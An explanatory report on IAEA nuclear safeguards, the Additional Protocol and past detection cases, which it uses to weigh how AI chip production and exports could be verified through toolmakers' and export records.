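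Large plutonium plants now combine these measures with accounts that operators update almost continuously. An unusual movement may alert inspectors even if the amount is well below 80 kg. But Bunn acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much the combination improves the odds in the table. An engineer can estimate a scale's error from repeated weighings, but there is no equally good way to estimate the chance that a determined government will find a blind spot in a camera system.

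### What "comprehensive" leaves out

The word refers to nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the agreement omits several things that a weapons programme would need.

The model comprehensive safeguards agreement does not require a state to declare a factory that makes centrifuge parts or a laboratory that tests empty centrifuges, because neither holds nuclear material. An enrichment plant counts as a facility, and the state must describe it before uranium arrives. Item-specific agreements can be broader in this respect, since they may list equipment and heavy water as well as nuclear material.

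A state does not have to declare how much uranium it mines or how much ore concentrate it produces for its own use. Inspectors therefore cannot use the basic safeguards accounts to check whether all the uranium from its mines reaches its fuel plants.

**Small quantities.** At a state's request, the agency exempts small holdings, up to roughly the same limits as under item-specific agreements. States with holdings below these limits and no nuclear material in a facility have also been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection rules. Under the original version, published in 1974, these states sent no initial report and received no inspectors, so the agency had little means of confirming that they qualified. The board recognised this weakness in 2005. The revised protocol requires an initial report and allows inspections.

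Under paragraph 14, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. It must confirm that the use breaks no earlier promise of peaceful use and that the material will not go into a weapon while outside safeguards. The state and the agency then agree on how long or in what circumstances the material will stay outside safeguards, and the state reports the total quantity and composition of the material. The agency has no right to approve the military activity or to see classified information about it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

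Paragraph 14 could let a state keep a large amount of highly enriched uranium out of inspectors' sight as submarine fuel. The agency would have a record of the total, but inspectors could not check each month that the fuel was still in the submarine. According to Bunn, no state had used this exemption by 2004.

The agreement also does not stop a state from moving openly toward a weapon. As Bunn points out, a government could produce plutonium under full inspection, withdraw from the NPT, expel the inspectors and then use the plutonium in bombs. Inspectors can verify that the material is in its container until they are expelled, and other governments then have to decide what to do. Safeguards do not prevent theft by criminals or terrorists either, and each state remains responsible for guarding the material.

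### The limits on intrusion

Much of the model protects the inspected state. The agency must avoid hampering economic and technological development or causing "undue interference" in plants, and it may ask for only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. Bunn describes the text as a compromise between governments that wanted to protect their nuclear industries and governments that wanted intrusive inspections but in many cases would not have to accept them.

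Several provisions protect commercial secrets. A state can ask the agency to study sensitive drawings on the state's premises instead of taking copies to Vienna. It can also ask for a separate material balance area around a secret process step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without learning exactly what happens inside. The agency may not pass what it learns to other governments, apart from limited reporting to its board.

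The state can also refuse individual inspectors, whom the agency proposes by name. Repeated refusals may go to the board, but this did not prevent abuse. According to Bunn, Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War accepted essentially only Eastern European inspectors, whom it considered more sympathetic.

The most precise limits are on inspectors' time. The model counts in person-days, each of which allows one inspector up to eight hours in a plant. For every reactor, the agency may add a sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days, to the state's annual total. At a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the maximum is

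person-days per year = 30 × √E,

where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. The maximum for such a plant can never be lower than 450 person-days. Facilities with no more than five effective kilograms receive at most one routine inspection a year.

For the plant with 8,000 kg of plutonium, the formula allows about 2,680 person-days of inspection a year. Keeping one inspector there around the clock takes 1,095 person-days, so the agency could have two on duty at all times. Inspection at a plant that handles 100 kg a year is limited to 450 person-days, which is too few for continuous presence even though 100 kg is more than 12 significant quantities. The limits therefore constrain inspectors most at reactors and smaller plutonium plants.

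The older rules restricted inspections less. They limited the number of visits but not the number of inspectors on each visit, and Bunn notes that all power reactors met their threshold for continuous access. He describes INFCIRC/153 as "both more and less comprehensive than its predecessor". It covers far more places but can give inspectors fewer powers at each one.

### The dispute over undeclared material

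A state's declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. The model agreement clearly requires a state to declare all its civil nuclear material, but lawyers disagree about how far the agency may go to check that a state without an Additional Protocol has done so.

The agency bases its position on paragraph 2, which gives it a duty to ensure that safeguards apply to all material. On its reading, this includes material that the state has failed to declare, since otherwise a state could reduce the agency's responsibilities by lying. The IAEA's glossary states that a comprehensive agreement is "not limited to the nuclear material declared by a State". Laura Rockwood, a former head of the safeguards section of the agency's legal office, defended this reading in 2014, relying largely on decisions the board took after the discovery of Iraq's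 secret programme in 1991.

In Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014), the legal scholar Dan Joyner stresses that paragraph 2 applies safeguards "in accordance with the terms of" the agreement. Those terms, he says, contain detailed procedures for checking declared material but provide only the special inspection for undeclared material. Joyner concludes that the agency's authority extends no further than these procedures. He also argues that the board cannot reinterpret a treaty between the agency and a state, since the agency is only one of the two parties.

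The historical record partly supports Joyner. He quotes the IAEA's official historian, David Fischer, who called the 1971 system "largely one of auditing the State's nuclear material accounts". Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the agency, wrote that for decades other governments expected it to verify only what states had declared. But both men describe special inspections as a way to look beyond the declaration. Their accounts are good evidence of how inspectors normally worked, but weaker evidence that the agency had no responsibility for undeclared material.

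Joyner's other main argument is that the agency's reading leads to absurd results. If paragraph 2 already let inspectors go anywhere, states would have had no reason to negotiate the Additional Protocol, which limits where inspectors can go and how. This is a good objection to a right of unlimited access, but it works less well against the narrower claim that the agency has a duty to judge whether a declaration is complete, with only limited means of finding out. On that view, the protocol gave the agency better means to carry out a duty it already had. Joyner rejects this distinction between means and duty, saying that tools and authority are the same thing.

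The narrower claim fits the text better, because paragraph 2 covers "all" material and the model allows special inspections when the information a state provides is inadequate. Under that claim, inspectors can study trade data or satellite images, ask questions and withhold a favourable conclusion, but access to an undeclared site still depends on the state's consent or a decision by the board.

When governments strengthened safeguards in the 1990s, they faced the same problem of deciding which measures the existing agreements allowed and which required a new one. A study by Brookhaven, an American national laboratory, described that question as fundamental to many of the proposals, according to Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014). The board put some measures into effect under the existing agreements and placed the others in the Additional Protocol.

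The argument returned when the agency began to plan inspections around each state as a whole instead of each type of plant. Russia and some other governments suspected that the agency was expanding its powers. The IAEA (2014) replied that the approach would create no additional rights or obligations, and that checking material accounts in the field would remain central to its work.

The IAEA historically began by verifying that a state's initial report was correct. It cannot effectively address completeness "without a high level of co-operation with the State", according to an article in its own bulletin.

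## Undeclared facilities and the Additional Protocol

An inspector can check whether a declaration is correct by comparing it with what is in the store, but checking whether it is complete means looking for things the state has not mentioned, possibly in places the agency has no right to enter. Three countries made the IAEA face this problem in the early 1990s. Iraq had hidden a weapons programme for years. North Korea's first report did not match the plutonium that inspectors sampled. South Africa had built nuclear weapons before it joined the NPT, and it helped the agency work out how much material it had produced.

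### Iraq: a secret programme beside inspected buildings

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors visited the two research reactors and the fuel laboratory it had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement provides. Inspectors then found that Iraq had used other buildings at Tuwaitha to separate plutonium, process uranium and test enrichment equipment. They had never been inside these buildings because Iraq had not declared them.

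The larger plants were elsewhere. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) lists two plants for electromagnetic separation, which sorts isotopes by bending a beam of charged atoms in a magnetic field. Iraq also had a centrifuge plant, a uranium conversion plant and a centre for developing and making weapons. Some of these were still under construction.

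Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, but the agreement did not require it to report much of the rest:

- **Home-produced uranium.** Iraq correctly declared the ore concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal. It also made more than 100 tons of its own, which was not yet pure enough to fall under full safeguards, and fed it into the secret conversion plant.
- **Workshops.** The factories that made magnets and centrifuge parts held no nuclear material.
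- **Unfinished plants.** Under the old 180-day rule, Iraq had no firm duty to mention several large plants that were close to completion.
- **Imports.** Foreign firms sold Iraq power supplies, centrifuge components and designs for conversion plants. No rule required the exporting states to tell the IAEA.

At least one other government had suspicions about the separation plant at Tarmiya before the war, and several were intercepting purchases for the centrifuge programme, but none gave the IAEA evidence that pointed to a location. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the agency could have acted even on a tip about Tarmiya, because it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. After the war, tips led inspectors to hidden equipment and to a large store of documents about the weapons programme.

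### North Korea: plutonium that did not match the report

North Korea's comprehensive agreement came into force in April 1992. In its initial report, the government said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and swabbed surfaces in the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff had handled it.

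Plutonium samples can reveal when somebody separated them. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the decay starts a new clock. If the separation was clean, then after *t* years

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(t ÷ 14.3) − 1.

The ratio is about 5% after one year and 16% after three. Plutonium from a single campaign should give a single date. The North Korean samples showed that there had been several campaigns, so the report of a single campaign was wrong.

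The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. The United States suspected that North Korea had removed as much as a full load of fuel from its reactor in 1989 and reprocessed it. U.S. officials gave the IAEA satellite images of two disguised structures near the reprocessing plant that appeared to be waste stores. Any waste there would have helped the agency estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated in total, because reprocessing waste contains most of the fuel's other radioactive products.

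North Korea refused access, saying the sites were military. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, requested a special inspection in February 1993, and the board backed him. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT, and the board reported the country to the Security Council. The council could not compel North Korea to comply either. North Korea later froze the plants under IAEA supervision as part of a deal with the United States.

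The agency detected a false declaration using only a comprehensive agreement, environmental samples and another government's satellite images. Its task was easier than in Iraq because all the suspect activity had taken place at or beside declared facilities. Because of the refusal, the agency could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had.

### South Africa: reconstructing past production

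South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 after years of running enrichment plants without safeguards. The IAEA's General Conference asked the agency to check that the country's initial report was complete. Inspectors had to compare the declared stock with everything South Africa could have produced.

For an enrichment plant, they can use a balance of uranium-235:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste.

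Small errors matter in this calculation. Suppose a plant's records show 490 tonnes of depleted uranium from years of operation. If the records misstate its average uranium-235 content by just 0.01 percentage points, the balance is off by 49 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two significant quantities. Such a discrepancy could come from a hidden stock or only from poor measurement many years earlier.

Inspectors therefore needed other evidence. South Africa let them go wherever they considered necessary and take environmental samples. They found a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned building, just outside the Pelindaba nuclear site, where researchers had worked on weapons. Questions about these places and some inventory discrepancies helped prompt the government to disclose in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons.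 It then let inspectors interview former managers and workers.

The agency found no indication that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete. Rosenthal and colleagues treat this as evidence that inspectors can reach reasonable assurance when they have broad access and a transparent host. However, South Africa wanted the agency to believe it and volunteered access to its records and former employees, which a state with something to hide would not do.

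### Programme 93+2

The IAEA's board first used powers the agency already had. In 1992 it confirmed that the agency could conduct special inspections under comprehensive agreements, though it expected these only on "rare occasions", and it moved up the deadline for reporting new plants. In 1993 it adopted a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and equipment.

At the end of that year, the agency's staff launched Programme 93+2 to produce a full set of proposals in about two years. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that by June 1995 the staff had divided the proposals into two parts.

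Part 1 contained measures that they believed existing agreements allowed. Inspectors could take environmental samples at places they already had a right to visit and make more unannounced inspections. The agency could also buy satellite images, collect published information and receive data from cameras and seals remotely.

Environmental sampling was the biggest technical change. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory examines individual particles too small to see. Uranium dust that contains far more than 0.7% uranium-235 shows that somebody has handled enriched uranium. By the end of June 1997, inspectors had taken baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states and at 39 hot cells (shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material) in 26 states. A later sample that differs from the baseline may reveal undeclared work.

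Part 2 contained the measures that needed a new agreement. In effect, the agency could use new methods in places it could already enter, but it needed each state's consent to require new declarations or visit new kinds of places. Even the existing rights depend on cooperation. In November 2026, CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors into one enrichment plant or shown them its design.

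A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) between July 1996 and April 1997, with 61 states taking part. The board approved it on 15 May 1997. No state has to sign a protocol, but according to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, a state with a comprehensive agreement must accept every provision if it signs, while states with item-specific or voluntary agreements may choose the provisions they want.

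### Article 2: a wider declaration

Under Article 2, the state describes its whole nuclear fuel cycle, which is the chain of activities from uranium mines to waste. It reports:

- research on the fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises, controls or commissions, even when no nuclear material is involved
- each building on the site of a nuclear facility, including what it is for
- the location and capacity of uranium mines and ore plants, and their total annual output
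- larger stocks of uranium that are not yet pure enough for full safeguards, material exempted from safeguards, and the location or further processing of certain waste
- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years
- the manufacture and export of listed equipment

The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol coming into force. The state updates most of it by 15 May each year.

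Some duties are weaker. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private research outside the government's control, and only when the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain waste. The state also draws the boundary of each site, although it must include buildings that provide essential services to the nuclear plant. If the agency thinks a place outside the boundary is connected with the site, it can ask what happens there.

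An honest declaration under the Additional Protocol would have shown inspectors the other buildings at Tuwaitha, the output of Iraq's uranium mines and some of its centrifuge workshops, though a dishonest one would have left them all out. The Protocol still helps because a state running a secret programme now has to hide many more things, and each one that inspectors find is evidence that the declaration was false.

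### Annexes I and II: who makes and sells the equipment

The Additional Protocol's two annexes are the closest nuclear equivalent to a declaration of chipmaking tools, because they cover the equipment used to make weapons material as well as the material itself.

Annex I lists fifteen activities. Seven concern enrichment, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges, and building laser or electromagnetic separation equipment. The others include building hot cells and making heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite, reactor control rods, machines that chop up spent fuel, and flasks for transporting that fuel.

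The state must declare every location where these activities take place and describe the "scale of operations". For a rotor workshop, this might be the number of tubes it makes each year. The duty applies to private firms, even if the workshop has never handled uranium or imported foreign technology. It therefore covers domestically built equipment that an exporter's records would miss.

Annex I covers making rotor tubes and assembling centrifuges, but not separately making bearings, end caps or outer casings. The state also does not have to give serial numbers or say where each finished rotor went. An inspector who knows that a workshop made 5,000 rotors can ask about them, but the annual declaration does not account for all 5,000.

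Annex II is much longer and covers exports of equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, including many of the centrifuge parts missing from Annex I. Every three months, the exporting state reports what it sent, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm the details. If a centrifuge supplier reports a delivery to a country with no declared centrifuge plant, the agency has an obvious reason to ask questions.

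Annex II often identifies equipment by measurable features. It defines rotor tubes as thin-walled cylinders made of certain high-strength materials, with walls of 12 mm or less and diameters of 75 to 400 mm. These details help governments apply the same rule, but equipment can fit the dimensions without serving a nuclear purpose, so inspectors who rely on dimensions alone can raise false alarms. In 2001, Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes 81 mm across. The United States argued that they were for centrifuges, but the IAEA reported in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of any use except rockets.

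Governments narrowed the annexes during the negotiations. The United States wanted states to report dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and industrial uses, but the proposal was dropped before the first formal draft in June 1996. As a result, machines that shape metal tubes can be essential to a centrifuge programme without appearing in either annex. The agency's staff had proposed reporting and checking both exports and imports, but Rosenthal and colleagues note that the final text requires reports only of exports and provides no systematic verification.

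Export reports also work only if the exporting state has agreed to make them. Libya secretly bought centrifuge equipment through a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The network had some of the parts made in Malaysia. Neither Pakistan nor Malaysia had a protocol in force at the time, so neither had to declare the work or the sales.

The export list reflected the suppliers' own list from the early 1990s. The board can amend either annex on the advice of experts, and a change takes effect after four months and does not require a new treaty. A similar process would be even more useful for chipmaking equipment, because a list of important tools might soon be out of date.

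For chips, rules like Annex I would show who makes lithography scanners or etchers and roughly how many, while rules like Annex II would show which tools cross borders. Neither would show how many tools are already installed in a state's fabs. To count those, a chip agreement would need an inventory closer to the accounts that comprehensive safeguards require for nuclear material.

### Articles 4 to 6: where inspectors may go

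Complementary access is the protocol's term for visits to places outside routine inspection. Article 4 bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" trying to verify the wider declaration. It cannot, for example, send inspectors to every declared workshop once a year just to check the entries. Inspectors do, however, check nuclear material accounts systematically.

The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. If inspectors are already at a site for a routine inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see any other place on that site with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours leaves little time to move machinery out of an undeclared laboratory, so this rule directly addresses the problem at Tuwaitha.

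Articles 4, 5 and 6 together set different rules for different places:

| Place | Reason for access | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | To check selectively that nothing is undeclared | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and apply seals |
| Declared mines, ore plants, exempted material and waste | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples and examine material records |
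| Closed and dismantled nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | The same as on a nuclear site |
| Declared research locations and equipment workshops outside nuclear sites | To resolve a question or inconsistency about the declaration | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, and examine production and shipping records |
| Anywhere else the agency specifies | The same | Take environmental samples first |

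The agency can use the access in the last row only to resolve a question or inconsistency, not to search the whole country. It must give the state a chance to explain, usually before asking for access. If inspectors do visit, they may at first only collect samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors at that location only if the results leave the matter unresolved. Anything further needs the state's agreement.

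The state can also say it cannot provide access, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, at an adjacent location or by other means. A similar exception applies to research locations and workshops outside nuclear sites, but not to the first three rows of the table.

These limits leave inspectors poorly equipped to investigate a weapons design office that has never handled nuclear material. They could wipe its desks for samples, but they would learn little from a clean sample about the calculations on its computers. Sampling works much better at a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant, where tiny particles escape and are hard to remove completely.

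### Articles 7 and 9: managed access and wide-area sampling

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons. The state might cover equipment, switch off a screen or lead inspectors along an agreed route. The arrangement must still let the agency do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

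Brazil reached a comparable arrangement in 2004 for its enrichment plant at Resende, although it had no Additional Protocol. Panels hid the centrifuges, but inspectors could see the pipes and valves around them. They needed to know where uranium entered and left, and they could check this without learning how Brazil had designed its rotors.

The host and the inspectors may still disagree about what is necessary. A state can mention in its declaration where it expects to need managed access, which gives both sides time to agree on the details. If they argued at the factory gate instead, the inspectors would lose the advantage of short notice.

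Article 9 concerns wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water, soil or vegetation at many points across a region to look for signs of a plant whose location they do not know. The agency cannot use it until the board approves the method and procedures, and more than two decades later the board still had not approved them. The protocol's sampling powers therefore help mainly when inspectors already have a place in mind.

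### How the parts work together

Suppose the imaginary state with reactors A and B now has a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It secretly builds a centrifuge plant in a warehouse far from any declared site.

1. **It needs rotors.** If it declares the workshop, the agency may ask why it makes more rotors than the country's declared plants require. If it hides the workshop, it has another secret to keep.

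2. **It needs uranium.** It reports mining 150 tonnes in a year, while only 120 tonnes reach declared plants and stores. The other 30 tonnes could yield about 138 kg of uranium enriched to 90% if the waste retained 0.3% uranium-235. That is about five significant quantities. The mining figures do not come with detailed accounts, however, so a smaller gap might look like an ordinary error.

3. **It imports valves.** A supplier state reports the sale and names the place of intended use. The importer has declared no such plant, and analysts begin to search satellite images.

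4. **Another government identifies the warehouse.** The agency asks for an explanation, finds it inadequate and gives 24 hours' notice. Inspectors take samples around the warehouse and find particles of highly enriched uranium, although the state has declared none. They can then return to look around and use radiation detectors.

The state could instead make its own valves, falsify its mining figures and choose a site that nobody suspects. If it declared every part of the programme as something else, the agency would have to notice inconsistencies in the declarations. If it refused access to the warehouse, the agency could request a special inspection, but the state could refuse that too, as North Korea did.

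### State-level evaluation

To spot connections like these, IAEA analysts evaluate each state as a whole. They compare its declarations with inspection results, environmental samples, satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. They also ask whether the declared plants and research make sense together. A state that trains many centrifuge engineers but declares no enrichment work would deserve a closer look.

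By 1997, the agency had set up a committee of senior staff to review these evaluations and recommend follow-up. The agency bases its broader conclusion on the evaluations. Nine states received that conclusion for 2001, according to the IAEA.

The IAEA counted 144 states with Additional Protocols in force in June 2025, including 138 that also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. For 2025, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to figures the European Union cited from the IAEA's annual safeguards report. Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026.

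### The detection record

Comprehensive safeguards have a good record with declared material. Rosenthal and colleagues found no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT agreement. Their record with undeclared facilities is poor, as Baker concluded in his 2023 review of nuclear verification. The best-known cases came to light in different ways:

| State | Undeclared or previously unknown activity | How it came to light |
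|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment, plutonium separation and weapons development | Inspections after the 1991 war, helped by intelligence |
| North Korea | More plutonium separation than reported | Inspectors' samples in 1992, followed by American satellite images |
| Iran | An enrichment plant under construction at Natanz | An exiled opposition group in 2002 |
| Libya | A centrifuge programme and weapons designs | The government's own announcement in 2003, after talks with Britain and the United States |
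| South Korea | Small laboratory experiments in enrichment and plutonium separation | The government's disclosure in 2004 |
| Syria | A building at Dair Alzour that was very likely a reactor | An Israeli air strike in 2007 and American intelligence released in 2008 |

North Korea is the only case in which routine safeguards work provided the first firm evidence of a false declaration. The cases are not all equally damning, though. Iran had not yet accepted the earlier deadline for reporting new plants, so it could build at Natanz for some time without having to tell the agency. The South Korean experiments involved tiny quantities of material. By contrast, a reactor at Dair Alzour would have been a large facility that Syria had to declare, and nobody alerted inspectors before Israel destroyed the site.

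Inspectors were often more successful once they knew where to look. In 2003, Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop until it had substantially renovated the site, but the samples still contained enriched uranium that did not match what Iran had declared. It is harder to determine what a destroyed building was used for. In August 2026, nearly nineteen years after the strike on the Syrian building, Syria and the IAEA were still agreeing on practical steps to settle their outstanding issues, Syria's state news agency reported (Hadawe, 2026, *Syria, IAEA agree on steps to resolve outstanding safeguards issues*).

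The Additional Protocol has had far fewer tests. South Korea discovered some of its undeclared experiments while preparing its first declaration under the protocol, then told the agency. This is a modest success for the wider reporting duty, which prompted officials to ask their own scientists what they had done. But it provides little evidence of how well the protocol would work against a government determined to keep a secret.

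Iran is a harder test of the protocol, which it applied provisionally from late 2003 to early 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021. During the second period, inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse that Israel had publicly identified, and found uranium particles that Iran had not explained. In 2020, Iran refused for months to let inspectors visit two other locations, but admitted them after the board called on it to cooperate. Samples from both locations also contained uranium.

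The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) still found no technically credible explanation for undeclared material and activities at three places, including Turquzabad. It linked them to a secret, organised nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. The protocol therefore helped uncover evidence of undeclared work, but it did so years after most of that work had ended and with outside information about where to look.

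There is no comparable case of inspectors using the protocol to discover an active secret enrichment plant without a tip. None of the 75 states with the broader conclusion has turned out to have been running a weapons programme at the time. There are at least three possible reasons: the protocol may deter cheating, states that plan to cheat may avoid signing it, or inspectors may have missed something. The second reason makes the clean record less impressive, because most governments that accept intrusive inspection probably have little to hide. There are too few known attempts to cheat to calculate a reliable detection rate like the one for losses in a reprocessing plant.

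The IAEA is less independent than the record suggests. Several of the discoveries depended on intelligence from spies and satellites, and the governments that run them choose what to reveal and when. They may withhold information to protect a source, or pass on a claim that is wrong. Blix argued after Iraq that the agency had to use all the information available to it, including intelligence. But when his staff showed the board American images of the suspected waste stores in North Korea, they were asking it to accept evidence from a government with its own stake in the dispute. The separate plutonium samples made that evidence much easier to trust.

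## Chip verification that depends on foreign toolmakers

Companies and export-control offices already keep most of the records needed for a verification regime based on toolmakers' data, though nobody runs one. When ASML sells a lithography scanner, it knows the serial number, the model, the buyer and the delivery address. If the sale needs an export licence, a government also has the buyer's statement of what the machine is for. Engineers then install and calibrate the scanner inside the fab and return to maintain it. An inspectorate could use their visits and the spare parts they fit to work out where the machine is and roughly how heavily it is used.

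*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how officials or auditors could use records like these to check AI chip exports. An auditor picks a random sample of exported chips and compares the licence, invoice and purchase order with what the government authorised. They then check the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's logs. Later, an inspector can visit the data centre and read the serial numbers.

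They rate the document checks as low in effectiveness and the visits as high. Companies can forge documents, and a seller is generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the chips, unless the seller knew a diversion was planned. American export filings also show only total shipments over time, which correspond to receipts in a nuclear material balance. They don't show which chips are on site today, which would be the closing stock.

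Visits can fail too. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers.

A scanner would be much harder to fake or lose than a chip. ASML's most advanced EUV machines weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). The company deploys only about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. These are DUV machines that put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. An inspectorate could track each scanner, which it could never do with millions of chips.

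### Where the suppliers are concentrated

ASML's monopoly on EUV scanners matters most for the most advanced chips, which the market research firm TrendForce (2025) notes are costly and hard to make reliably with DUV alone. ASML had 98.7% of the immersion DUV market in 2024, and Japan's Nikon had the rest. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, ASML bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The German company Zeiss makes the optics in a subsidiary that ASML partly owns and that works exclusively with ASML on EUV.

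ASML, TSMC (which both fabricates and packages chips) and the three large makers of high-bandwidth memory could together use their own records to account for most of the world's leading AI chips.

China has its own chipmakers, chiefly SMIC for processors and CXMT for memory. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* puts China's process for making processors three to five years behind TSMC's, and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory companies. The chips they make do not appear in TSMC's or Samsung's production records, but ASML has records of the foreign scanners they use. To leave no trace with any foreign supplier, a state would need its own logic dies, memory and packaging, and its own tools to make them. But inspectors could not tell from a trace at one stage of production how many chips were finished.

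### How far the model matches item-specific safeguards

| Feature | Item-specific safeguards | Supplier-based chip verification |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An agreement lists the item, often as a condition of supply | A company sells or services the item, or a government licenses it |
| Coverage | Listed plants, equipment and material | Tools, parts and chips with a known foreign supplier |
| Products | Nuclear material that a listed plant uses or produces | No general duty to account for the chips a tool makes |
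| Copies | Only under a special clause | No duty to declare them, though the original maker may sue |
| Loss of sight | Home-built plants running on home-produced material, exemptions, expired agreements | Home-built tools, resold or dismantled tools, lapsed servicing |
| Who checks | The IAEA | Suppliers and the exporting governments |

The nuclear comparison fits closely for coverage and loss of visibility. A scanner that China designs and builds itself is like reactor B in the earlier example, the home-built reactor running on home-made fuel.

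The nuclear analogy is weaker for products. Plutonium from a listed reactor stays under safeguards when it moves to another plant, but no similar obligation applies to chips made with an ASML scanner. The closest equivalent is an American export rule that extends licensing to some foreign goods made with American technology, though a licence requirement doesn't provide a count of the chips.

An agreement could borrow the nuclear rule and cover every AI chip that a listed scanner has helped to print. Because each wafer goes through lithography dozens of times, one listed scanner on a production line would bring the line's whole output under the agreement, even if home-built scanners printed the other layers. The agreement would not cover chips from a line with no listed scanner.

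The comparison between export controls and item-specific safeguards fails on what the recipient has agreed to. Under the safeguards, a state that receives a reactor agrees to inspections in return. Export controls either block the sale or allow it under a license whose conditions mostly bind the companies involved. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. The ban has therefore kept the machines out, but China has made no commitment under it, and inspectors have no machines there to visit.

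Denying tools and servicing can even reduce what suppliers see. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion DUV tools to five Chinese companies and servicing the machines they already have. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs are preparing by using outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. A servicing ban would probably hurt their output, but it would also remove ASML's engineers, who are better placed than any other outsiders to know what is in the fabs.

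Scher and colleagues would use export controls differently. Their draft agreement combines controls on chips and manufacturing inputs with tracking of new chips, but China would help lead the coalition that applies these measures. Inspectors would then have China's consent, which they lack today. China might still distrust lists held by foreign companies, and those companies' governments might be reluctant to share them.

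### Home-built DUV scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV scanners. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), published in The Straits Times. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Both reports relied on anonymous sources. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its operations, so outsiders learned of the machines through leaks rather than supplier records.

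"Mass production" is an overstatement for five machines. They are due to go to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong for testing on production lines, not for volume output. Nobody has shown one in public or disclosed how many wafers it can process in an hour. JP Morgan Chase analysts cautioned that making a handful of scanners is different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of wafer runs.

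The design reportedly prints features for 28-nanometre chips in one exposure and can reach the 7-nanometre class by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC already makes its most advanced chips this way on ASML machines. The Financial Times compared an earlier prototype, which SMIC has been testing since September 2025, to a scanner ASML released in 2008. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports that the new machines still need some critical parts from Japan.

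If Aishengna met both targets, China would have about 25 of these scanners by the end of 2027. It imported around 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 alone, so nearly all its advanced lithography would still be foreign.

A small share of lithography could still produce many chips by the standards of an AI agreement. For one scanner,

wafers per year = exposures per hour × working hours ÷ exposures per wafer.

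Suppose a home-built machine exposes 100 wafers an hour, less than a third as many as ASML's best, and runs 5,000 hours a year. If each finished wafer needs 50 immersion exposures, the machine can support 10,000 wafers a year. With 20 good AI dies per wafer, that is 200,000 dies. These figures are illustrative, and the real ones could be far lower. But even at a tenth of that output, five machines could support 100,000 dies a year if the state also had enough memory, packaging and other tools. That is far more than the small groups of chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

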